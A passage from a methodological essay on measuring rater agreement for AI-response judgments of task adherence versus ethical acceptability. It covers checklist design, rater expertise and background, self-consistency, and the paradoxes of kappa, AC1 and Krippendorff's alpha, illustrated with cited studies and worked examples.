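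Two experts then separately judged three models' responses to 100 of the dilemmas, marking which criteria each response met. Their kappa was 0.75, well above the average of 0.31 for harm in *DisaBench* and above the 0.53 for the *INFOBENCH* checklist. But the *INFOBENCH* figure measures agreement on which of two models did better, not on single criteria as in *MOREBENCH*. The same raters can produce quite different figures at these two levels, as in the five-requirement example.

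The criteria also don't directly measure whether a response is morally acceptable. The researchers wanted a list that would be fair to either side of a dilemma. To test this, they had experts write high-quality arguments for one conclusion in 30 dilemmas, and other experts write equally good arguments for the opposite conclusion. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. Two raters could therefore agree on every criterion and still disagree about whether the advice was right. Checking whether a response mentions a consideration is more like checking whether it followed an instruction than judging its conclusion.

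Even criteria written by experts can contain more than one demand. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas in *MOREBENCH*. The philosophers were told that each criterion should describe something most good responses would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked the criteria against this rule and proposed revisions, which another model reviewed. The process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%.

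Zhu and Lazar found that many of the original criteria combined several demands. For example, one required something to be both "suitable and humane". Others required a response to raise a consideration and explain how it affected the conclusion. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

The size of this change shows how much a criterion's wording can matter, but not that the revised wording is better. Criteria with fewer requirements are easier to meet, and the philosophers may have considered some of the extra requirements part of good reasoning. Language models also did all the checking, rewriting and scoring. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models the researchers compared for the task, so a more lenient one would probably have changed fewer criteria.

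Zhu and Lazar did not measure whether raters agreed more on the revised criteria. Simpler criteria would probably lead to fewer mistakes, but making them easier to meet could lower kappa. If two raters each make mistakes on 5% of checks, as before, and responses truly meet 70% of the criteria, kappa is 0.78. If a revision raises that share to 90%, kappa falls to 0.61, although raw agreement stays at 90.5%. A researcher who simplifies the ethics criteria but not the adherence criteria could create a gap in kappa this way even if the raters are just as accurate as before.

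### Matching the form of the two judgments

A researcher with two groups of raters can collect both overall verdicts and checklists for both questions. One group gives each response an overall yes or no on adherence and on acceptability, and the other completes a checklist for each question. Assigning raters to groups at random and varying which question comes first prevents the order effects that complicate the *INFOBENCH* and *ICLE++* results. If the gap between agreement on adherence and agreement on acceptability differs between the two groups, the form of the judgment affects the comparison.

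The two checklists need to be equally specific. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that would work for both. Before seeing any response, annotators write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request, with one demand in each. They include requirements that the request only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators work separately, and a senior reviewer merges their lists, keeping criteria that have consensus and dropping those that seem subjective.

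That last step raises agreement by removing the criteria people would have disagreed about, much as discarding disputed items does. The researcher should therefore record how many criteria the reviewer drops for each question. If the reviewer drops 5% of the adherence criteria and 40% of the ethics criteria, the ethics checklist covers much less of its subject, and similar kappas would not show this.

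Authors can also differ in how much detail they include. When two clinicians separately wrote checklists for the same ten consultations, Savkov and colleagues found that the second clinician's lists contained about 94% of the facts in the first's, but the first's contained only 78% of those in the second's, apparently because the second clinician had included more detail. Having the same people write the adherence and ethics criteria, with the same target for length, would reduce such differences. It would also help to have someone else check both lists for single items that contain two demands.

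Raters or researchers must then combine the answers in the same way for both questions. If raters combine them, they need to know which criteria are essential. In one *RubricBench* example, a language model noted that both responses had failed a mandatory requirement, then chose the one that met more of the other requirements. Another rater might reasonably have rejected both. It is safer for the researcher to set the rule for combining answers in advance, apply it to the separate answers, and report agreement on each criterion and on the combined result.

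Both questions should also have the same number of levels. *ABHBench* used one three-point scale for all its dimensions. If existing data have different scales, a researcher can merge levels, but should choose the dividing line before looking at agreement and also report the agreement with a different line.

Finally, raters who complete a checklist can give an overall verdict at the end. An ethics checklist for the tobacco plan might ask whether the response avoids marketing to children, false health claims and illegal sales. Raters could agree on all three and still disagree about whether anyone should help to start the company. They could also agree that the plan contains every section on the adherence checklist but disagree about whether the user could act on it. If overall verdicts differ from the checklist much more often for ethics than for adherence, the ethics checklist is missing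 more of what raters care about. In that case, equal agreement on the two checklists would not mean that the two questions are equally easy to agree on.

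## Who the raters are: expertise, training and diversity

Two rating tasks with the same form may still use different kinds of raters. Researchers who study instruction following often use specialists, as Zeng and colleagues did when two members of their own team judged the pairs. Researchers who study ethics or safety often want a range of opinion, so they recruit from the general public. If the specialists agree with each other more than members of the public do, the difference could be due to who the raters are rather than what they were asked to judge.

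### What counts as expertise

Researchers call raters "experts" for at least three different reasons:

- They know the subject. A lawyer who specialises in tobacco licensing can tell whether the business plan leaves out a licence that the company needs.
- They have practised with the guidelines. An annotator who has rated hundreds of responses knows how the team treats a plan with a missing section.
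- They have training in ethics. A moral philosopher is used to distinguishing between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

Subject knowledge can raise agreement by reducing mistakes. If a response proposes a plan that lacks a required licence, two lawyers should both notice, while raters who know nothing about licensing have to guess. But people who know more also notice more to disagree about. Both lawyers might see that the plan's advertising would be illegal in some countries, and only one might think this serious enough to fail the response. Two lay raters would have agreed to pass the response because neither would have noticed the problem.

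Practice with guidelines gives raters shared habits, which raise agreement whether or not the habits are good. If a trainer tells raters to pass any plan with at least three sections, they will all pass a plan whose three sections are useless. Ethics training might correct errors of reasoning, pass on the habits of one philosophy department, or alert raters to considerations that they then weigh differently.

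Comparing trained adherence raters with a varied crowd judging ethics mixes the effect of the question with the effect of the rater pool. Suppose training adds 0.30 to kappa on either question, and kappa is 0.10 higher for adherence than for ethics within any one pool. The measured gap would be 0.40, with 0.30 of it due to training.

### Trained students and crowdworkers

In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had two groups label the same YouTube videos as harmful or harmless and assign the harmful ones to six categories. The "domain experts" were ten students of communication and digital media, who trained extensively on a written taxonomy and worked over four months. The other group was 544 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers had good approval records and passed five screening questions, but received no training. The median worker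 labeled 25 videos in about 18 minutes, or 44 seconds each.

| Raters | Videos used to measure reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,225 that several students labelled | Holsti's index of 0.88 on harmful or harmless; kappa of 0.76 on categories |
| Crowdworkers | A random 30%, with three workers per video | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 |

The 0.88 and the 0.21 are not comparable, because Holsti's index is a form of raw agreement. The students called about 82% of the videos harmful, leaving aside those that were unavailable. At that rate, two students labelling at random would agree about 71% of the time. If the 2,225 videos had the same mix, 0.88 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.59. The difference between the groups then shrinks from 0.67 to 0.38, which is still large. (Jo and Wojcieszak give a single alpha for the crowdworkers and do not specify whether it covers the yes-or-no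 question or the categories.)

The students' expertise consisted mostly of practice with the guidelines. Their raw agreement was highest (87%) for "addictive" harms, which the taxonomy defines by topics such as gambling, smoking and online gameplay, and lowest (59%) for hate and harassment. Someone without training might see no harm in a video of a person playing a computer game, but a student who has learned the taxonomy knows to label it "addictive".

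The crowdworkers' majority labels also predicted the students' labels barely better than chance, scoring 0.52 on a measure where chance is 0.50. The workers may have been careless or may have had a different idea of harm, and either would result in a low alpha.

### When the task and the annotators change together

In *SafeTutors*, a test of whether AI tutors harm students' learning, the question and the annotators both changed from one stage to the next. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, checked their items in three stages:

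| Stage | Annotators | Question | Mean Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six undergraduates in mathematics, physics or chemistry | Is this a scientifically sound and realistic student question? | 0.81 |
| 2 | Three doctoral students with teaching experience | Does the item really involve the teaching risk assigned to it? | 0.73 |
| 3 | 24 online workers with science degrees | The same, with simpler definitions | 0.68 |

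(These means come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives values 0.01 higher.) Hazra and colleagues attribute the decline to the task becoming more subjective and the annotators having less specialised training. But the doctoral students had more teaching experience than the undergraduates, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the first drop. Subjectivity is a more likely cause, although other things changed too. There was only one doctoral student for each subject, so the second opinion presumably came from someone in a different subject. The doctoral students could also answer "borderline", which the undergraduates could not.

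Between the second and third stages, the question stayed nearly the same and the annotators became less specialised, but the online workers also had simpler guidelines and could answer "unsure" instead of "borderline". The drop of 0.05 is no larger than the average difference between single questions and whole conversations within a stage, where the annotators were the same.

To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed at least one group to answer both questions. The undergraduates could have judged teaching risks, or the online workers could have judged whether questions were realistic. A study in which specialists judge adherence and a crowd judges ethics also lacks a group that judges both.

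### Physicians who disagree about quality

Experts can disagree often even when they apply written criteria in their own field. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI responses to medical questions, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a particular criterion. The HealthBench paper reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases and so agreed on 77.5%. This rate is probably higher than the earlier range because easy cases dominate the total. Since physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.36. That is only slightly above the average of 0.31 for harm in *DisaBench*.

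Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement among physicians. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the criterion for 15.8%. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The remaining 82% of the variation depended on the case or on inconsistency in physicians' judgment.

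Missing information seems to divide physicians more than medical uncertainty does. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was the only source of uncertainty. That is almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. They may have learned in training a common way to respond when medicine has no clear answer, but they could not have learned there what a particular patient had left out.

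### Whether training in ethics steadies moral verdicts

If ethics training made moral verdicts more stable, a researcher could expect less random disagreement from raters who had it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with pairs of well-known dilemmas. In one pair, a bystander saves five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by diverting it so that it kills one person instead and in the other by pushing a heavy person into its path. People are more likely to rate the two actions as morally equivalent if they read about the push first. The order should make no difference to someone with a settled view.

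In a blog post, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011), Schwitzgebel reported how many people rated the two actions the same:

| Respondents | Diverting first | Pushing first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Those with a philosophy PhD who specialised or had competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

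The order mattered about as much to philosophers as to everyone else. A larger follow-up by the same researchers, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, also varied the wording of a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. One version offered either saving 200 of 800 people for certain or a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. Among academics outside philosophy, the figures were 83% and 43%.

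These shifts can greatly affect agreement. Two philosophers who both read about deaths would agree 0.79² + 0.21² = 67% of the time, and two who both read about lives saved would agree 56% of the time. If each read a different version, they would agree 0.79 × 0.32 + 0.21 × 0.68 = 40% of the time.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these issues or already had stable opinions about them, although these subgroup comparisons had less statistical power.

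In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the philosopher Regina Rini disputes whether the 2012 study and a similar one test expertise at all. Rini argues that philosophers know the trolley cases and lay people generally do not, so the two groups are doing different tasks. Rini also suggests that the experiments may have recorded fleeting reactions, which philosophers would not use to build a theory. The follow-up study partly answers this second point because it looked separately at people who said their opinions were stable. But it relied on their own reports of stability and still used familiar cases.

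Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found some evidence that moral philosophers' judgments are less biased than lay people's. They adapted five known biases to moral scenarios. Across all five, the effect was smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one scenario, diverting a shark would save five swimmers but kill a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned the rescue or the death significantly affected lay people's answers but not philosophers'. Wiegmann acknowledged in the comments that the lay result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

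This evidence does not support assuming that raters with ethics training will give steadier verdicts. Even raters with steady verdicts can disagree with each other. If one philosopher always judges actions by their consequences and another always forbids using a person as a means, they might disagree about the push every time.

### Raters' backgrounds

The DICES-350 dataset allows a fairly direct test of whether raters disagree because they come from different social groups, as many people would expect. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes how 123 raters in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity.

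*AltRA-Test* (2026) reports agreement of 0.20 for the whole pool of raters and between 0.14 and 0.25 within each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender or race. Recruiting from only one of these groups would therefore have changed agreement little, and in some cases lowered it. If differences between groups caused most of the disagreement, raters from the same group would agree much more than the whole pool does.

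Raters' backgrounds still affect safety ratings. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images from 630 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated how harmful the images were to them personally at 1.08 on average, and men at 0.85. But the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily, and a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man only about 55% of the time.

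The researchers also compared agreement within each group to agreement between its members and everyone else, using a method from *GRASP* (2023). A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Among broad groups based on age, gender or ethnicity alone, Black raters had the highest ratio, 1.12, and the only one that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some narrower groups had higher ratios, with 1.38 for Black raters in Generation Z and 1.29 for Black millennials. A pool balanced only on broad categories could miss such differences.

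Raters trained on safety policies rated many images as safe that people in the diverse pool considered harmful, especially images involving bias or stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that this may reveal gaps in the policies. Training can thus narrow what raters look for, which could make them agree more with one another but less with the public.

When Oesterling and colleagues modelled how individual DICES raters made their decisions, they also found systematic differences in safety priorities between demographic groups. They warn that a majority vote would suppress some of these perspectives. But none of these studies had the same people rate task adherence, so they cannot show whether background affects ethical judgments more.

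### How far raters agree with themselves

Raters who change their own minds from one day to the next will also disagree with each other. Suppose rater A would say yes to an item with probability *p* and rater B with probability *q*, and that each answer is independent of the others. If A rates the item twice, the two answers will match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A and B will agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which can be rewritten as:

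agreement between raters = average agreement with themselves − (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is never negative, so two raters' expected agreement with each other cannot exceed the average of their expected agreement with themselves. For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, A is self-consistent 82% of the time and B 52%, for an average of 67%. The last term is 9 percentage points, so they agree with each other 67 − 9 = 58% of the time. The same relationship holds for a set of items when each term is averaged over the set.

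A researcher can use this to divide a gap in raw agreement into two parts. In a hypothetical study, the same raters produce these results:

| | Agreement with themselves | Agreement with each other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task adherence | 92% | 85% | 7 points |
| Ethical acceptability | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Raters agree with each other 15 points less on ethics than on task adherence. Lower self-consistency accounts for 12 of those points, and lasting differences between raters, such as different values, account for only 3. *AltRA-Test* notes that repeated ratings also help separate genuine minority views from noise, which the variety of labels alone cannot do.

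Even specialists can be inconsistent in their own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time on breast biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer. Another study they cite found 48% agreement on such biopsies. The two studies may not have calculated agreement in the same way, but inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained 82% in that dataset comes from inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it could be 20% to 40%.

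### Giving both questions to the same people

The most direct way to remove differences between pools is to have the same people judge adherence and ethics on the same items. In a counterbalanced design, half of them judge adherence for every item in one session and ethics in a later one, while the other half do the reverse. Separate sessions make it less likely that a rater who has just called a response immoral will also mark it as failing the task. If order still affects the answers, the researcher can compare the first sessions alone, since neither half had yet seen the other question.

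Item order can also affect agreement. If every rater sees the dilemmas in the same order, an order effect may push them all the same way and go unnoticed, whereas it will appear as disagreement if each rater sees a different random order. The researcher should use the same method for both questions, and preferably randomise, because raters whose verdicts depend on what they have just read don't have a settled standard.

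Training should be equal too, with the same number of hours, practice items and rounds of feedback for each question. Screening is harder to equalise. *SafeTutors* admitted annotators only after they matched at least 80% of preset answers on practice items. Such a rule would mainly remove careless people if used for adherence, but it could also remove people who hold a different moral view if used for ethics. Attention checks with undisputed answers, such as whether a response is in English, are a safer test for both questions.

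A researcher who wants to compare experts with the public can recruit both, provided each pool rates both adherence and ethics. The researcher can then calculate the gap in agreement between the two questions separately for each pool. Reporting agreement within and between demographic groups for both questions would also show whether raters' background affects agreement more on one than the other.

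Each rater should judge some items again, at least a week later and without being told which ones. The repeats should include clear and borderline items for both questions. If 20 raters each repeat 20 items, that gives 400 pairs of answers per question, enough to estimate a self-consistency of 80% to within about 4 points. The true margin will be somewhat wider, because answers from the same rater tend to be alike. Raters who remember their first answers will also look more consistent than they are, so the limit on agreement may be lower than the estimate.

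## Choosing and reporting the agreement statistic

The choice of statistic can create a gap even when the same raters answer both questions, in the same form and with equally detailed standards. This can happen even if the researcher computes the same statistic for both questions. Kappa depends partly on label frequencies, which can differ a lot between adherence and ethics. For example, ordinary requests may produce many failures to follow the instruction but very few responses that anyone would call immoral.

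### The two kappa paradoxes

In *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990), Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti showed that pairs of raters who agree equally often can have very different kappas. One cause is prevalence, the share of items that carry a given label. Suppose raters A and B judge 100 responses, nearly all of which are morally acceptable:

| | B says acceptable | B says unacceptable | Total |
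|---|---|---|---|
| A says acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A says unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 responses, as in the earlier adherence example, where each said yes half of the time and kappa was 0.80. Here each says "acceptable" 90% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. It is lower because the same 10 disagreements are measured against the 18 expected by chance, compared with 50 in the adherence example.

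The same thing happens in real studies. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and summarise Reddit posts about harms from AI, and two researchers checked samples of 100. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a post described such a harm, with a kappa of 0.78. They agreed slightly more often, 92% of the time, on whether a summary was factual, but kappa was only 0.29. About 36 of the 100 posts described a harm, while 93 of the 100 summaries were factual.

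Kappa also depends on whether the two raters use each label equally often. In both rows of this table, the raters agree on 60 of 100 items:

| | Both say yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both say no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar yes rates (A 60%, B 70%) | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Different yes rates (A 60%, B 30%) | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.26 |

With similar yes rates, expected agreement is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54%. With different rates, it is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 46%. The same 60% is further above chance in the second case, so the pair who differ more about how often to say yes have twice the kappa. (Statisticians call the frequencies "symmetrical" when both raters favour the same label, a term that *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* also uses.)

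Those two pairs also differ in how many yes labels they give in total. To hold the total constant, suppose that each rater says yes to 50 items and they agree on 60. Kappa is 0.20. If A instead says yes to 70 items and B to 30, and they still agree on 60, kappa is 0.31. A lenient rater and a strict one judging ethics could therefore have a higher kappa than two equally strict raters judging adherence, even if both pairs agree equally often.

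### Three alternatives to kappa

Researchers who worry about these paradoxes usually turn to one of three other measures:

- Prevalence-adjusted kappa, which many papers call PABAK, assumes that chance agreement on a two-label question is always 50%. The formula then simplifies to 2 × raw agreement − 1. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes, it depends only on observed agreement, so it is raw agreement on a different scale.
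- Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' yes rates. This term is 0.5 when the labels are balanced and shrinks towards 0 as one label comes to dominate. Kappa's chance term grows towards 1 in the same situation.
- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the pool of all raters' labels would differ.

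For questions with more than two labels, AC1's chance term is the sum of π(1 − π) over all the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term cannot exceed 0.5. The term depends on label frequencies, since π is a label frequency, so *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* is mistaken in describing it as independent of them.

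The measures give different results for the tables above. Each row lists how many items both raters said yes to, only A did, only B did, and neither did:

| Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 5, 5, 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 45, 15, 25, 15 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
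| 25, 35, 5, 35 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Suppose the 45, 5, 5, 45 row comes from adherence and the 85, 5, 5, 5 row from ethics. Adherence is then 0.36 higher on kappa, equal on prevalence-adjusted kappa, and 0.08 lower on AC1. Alpha nearly matches kappa here. The two differ when one rater is stricter than the other, because alpha pools the raters' labels and so, unlike kappa, doesn't rise just because their yes rates diverge.

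### Equally accurate raters

These tables hold raw agreement constant, but a researcher usually wants to know whether raters judge one question more reliably than the other. Suppose every item has a correct label, each of two raters chooses it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82% of items, whatever the mix of correct labels.

If the share of unacceptable items changes to 10%, each rater labels 90% of those items correctly and mistakes 10% of the others for unacceptable, so each rater labels 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of all items unacceptable. Expected agreement for kappa is 0.18² + 0.82² = 70.5%. Observed agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.39. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 29.5%, so AC1 is (0.82 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) = 0.74.

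| Unacceptable items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

These raters are equally good at judging adherence and ethics, but if half of the adherence items are failures and a tenth of the ethics items are unacceptable, they will appear better at adherence by 0.25 on kappa and better at ethics by 0.10 on AC1.

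Prevalence-adjusted kappa appears to solve the problem only because the raters are equally accurate on both kinds of item. If they are instead right about 95% of acceptable items and 75% of unacceptable ones, perhaps because some harms are easy to miss, they agree on 90.5% of acceptable items and 62.5% of unacceptable ones. As the share of unacceptable items falls from 50% to 10%, raw agreement rises from 76.5% to 87.7%, prevalence-adjusted kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.75, and AC1 rises from 0.55 to 0.84, while kappa falls from 0.51 to 0.42. No coefficient has the same value at every prevalence unless the raters' errors happen to follow the pattern it assumes.

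### The dispute over AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. Gwet argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, whereas kappa's chance term treats every label as a possible guess. If nearly all the labels are the same, raters probably found most items easy and seldom guessed, so there is little chance agreement to remove. AC1 estimates the share of items that involve guessing as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels are balanced. Gwet assumes that a guess between two labels produces a match half the time, so the chance-agreement term is half that share, 2π(1 − π).

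However, nearly identical labels don't always mean that raters found the items easy. Suppose two raters don't read the responses and each mark a random 10% as unacceptable. They agree 82% of the time, as often as the careful raters above. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.78, higher than the 0.74 that the careful raters get when 10% of items are unacceptable.

Werner Vach and Oke Gerke object to AC1 partly on these grounds in *Gwet's AC1 Is Not a Substitute for Cohen's Kappa* (2023). They point out that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which raters would disagree by chance, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, when labels become more skewed and raw agreement stays the same, AC1 rises, whereas kappa falls. Kappa is always 0 when two raters' labels are unrelated, but AC1 can be positive or negative.

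One can also defend kappa's sensitivity to prevalence directly. Agreement on a single label is the share of its uses, counted across both raters, in which the other rater chose the same label. When the raters with 90% accuracy judge a balanced set, agreement on "unacceptable" is 82%. When 10% of items are unacceptable, it drops to 50%, and half of the responses that each rater flags are acceptable. The labels from the second set are less useful to a developer who wants to find unacceptable responses, and the fall in kappa from 0.64 to 0.39 reflects that.

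Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, conclude that high raw agreement with a low alpha comes from label prevalence and does not show that a judge is reliable. They translated chatbot responses from English into five other languages and measured how consistently language models judged the versions. When judging whether a response was a refusal, the model Command-A gave matching labels 99.89% of the time for requests about topics such as financial advice, but alpha was 0.00. For requests about violence and crime, its labels matched only 95.97% of the time, yet alpha was 0.91.

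Hardly any of the advice responses were refusals, so even if the judge labelled almost all of them correctly, as supporters of AC1 could argue, that set could not show whether the judge would recognise a refusal. The alpha of 0.91 on the other set suggests that it would. A kappa or alpha near zero on very skewed labels is therefore weak evidence about the raters, in either direction.

The dispute matters much less when labels are roughly balanced. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), annotators checked whether newspaper articles were about uncertainty over economic policy, and 61% of the articles they compared were about it. Kappa was 0.74, prevalence-adjusted kappa was 0.75 and AC1 was 0.76.

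### Skewed labels in recent studies

Recent papers contain much larger differences between coefficients. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, asked 46 annotators to grade search results using increasingly strict questions. On the strictest question, whether a document was complete, they answered yes in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. These figures imply raw agreement of about 88%, with agreement of about 93% on "no" but only 48% on "yes".

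In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed 92.6% of the time when they checked labels on records of AI agents' work. Kappa was 0.067 because the experts marked nearly every label as correct. At that level of raw agreement, prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.85.

When every item gets the same label, kappa breaks down completely. Observed and expected agreement are both 100%, so the formula becomes 0 / 0. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that kappa is then undefined, not perfect. Researchers handle this case in incompatible ways:

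- Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five language models sort prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. All five labelled all 320 prompts from one source as code, and the paper gives kappa as 1.000.
- In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave matching scores to 14 of 14 models on one attribute, and the paper gives kappa as 0.00.
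- Vishnubhotla and colleagues print a dash.

A single dissenting label can reduce kappa to 0. If A marks all 100 responses as acceptable and B marks 99 of them, observed and expected agreement are both 99%, so kappa is 0. Young and Moody's models produced a similar result on a second source, where the majority label was "code" for all 473 prompts but the models were not always unanimous. Kappa was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 1.000. A reader could easily take this as total disagreement, but *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a larger follow-up, found that raw agreement averaged 97.5% on the same 473 prompts.

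Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, offer an example in which kappa is clearly negative. Two tax lawyers rated language-model summaries of 28 legal issues from 1 to 5. For the form of the summaries, their scores matched 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for close scores, was 0.98. The published averages are enough to reconstruct the scores:

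| | Second lawyer gives 5 | Second lawyer gives 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer gives 5 | 22 | 2 |
| First lawyer gives 4 | 4 | 0 |

The lawyers never both gave the same summary a 4, the score for a slight flaw in form, so kappa is below zero. They also never differed by more than one point, so AC2 is close to 1. But AC2 is that high partly because the scale had three lower scores, which neither lawyer used, and these make a difference between 4 and 5 look small. With 4 and 5 as the only labels, AC1 is 0.74.

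### Ordered scales and pooled questions

Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty for the raters' actual disagreements to the average penalty expected by chance. The researcher chooses how fast the penalty grows with the distance between two ratings. Linear weights penalize a two-level difference twice as much as a one-level difference, and squared weights penalize it four times as much.

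Suppose that two raters score 100 responses from 1 to 3, and each gives 35 ones, 30 twos and 35 threes. Their scores match on 80 responses. The weights then matter as much as the raters do:

| The 20 disagreements | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one level apart | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| All two levels apart | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, when raters disagreed about access and deployment, their ratings were always one level apart. Kappa was 0.912 with squared weights and lower without weights. Either version is reasonable, but a comparison of agreement on adherence and ethics needs the same weighting for both.

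The number of levels also affects weighted and unweighted kappa differently. Suppose two raters' impressions of a set of responses follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8. If each rater answers yes to the half they consider better, they agree about 80% of the time and kappa is 0.59. If they report the same impressions on a scale with many levels, kappa with squared weights approaches 0.80, while unweighted kappa approaches 0 because exact matches become rare.

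For ordered scales, as for two labels, the choice of coefficient can reverse a comparison between questions. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, had two annotators rate AI-written justifications for fact-checks from 0 to 10:

| | Alpha | AC2 | Ratings within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
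| Correctness | 0.419 | 0.764 | 76% |
| Coherence | −0.043 | 0.822 | 92% |

The annotators agreed more about correctness than about coherence according to alpha, but less according to AC2. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the narrow range of the ratings. A narrow range probably also lowered alpha for sentence structure in the student essays.

Researchers sometimes pool several questions into one coefficient, which can inflate it. Suppose raters label at random, but say yes 90% of the time to one question and 10% of the time to another. Kappa is 0 for each question. If the researcher combines the answers, raw agreement is 82% and the overall yes rate is 50%, so kappa is 0.64. The raters appear to agree well only because they know which question usually gets a yes. In Granqvist and colleagues' drug-discovery study, Fleiss's kappa was 0.54 when they pooled all four dimensions,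 although the four separate values average 0.36 at most. They explain that variation between the dimensions raised the pooled figure.

### Why verbal labels do not transfer

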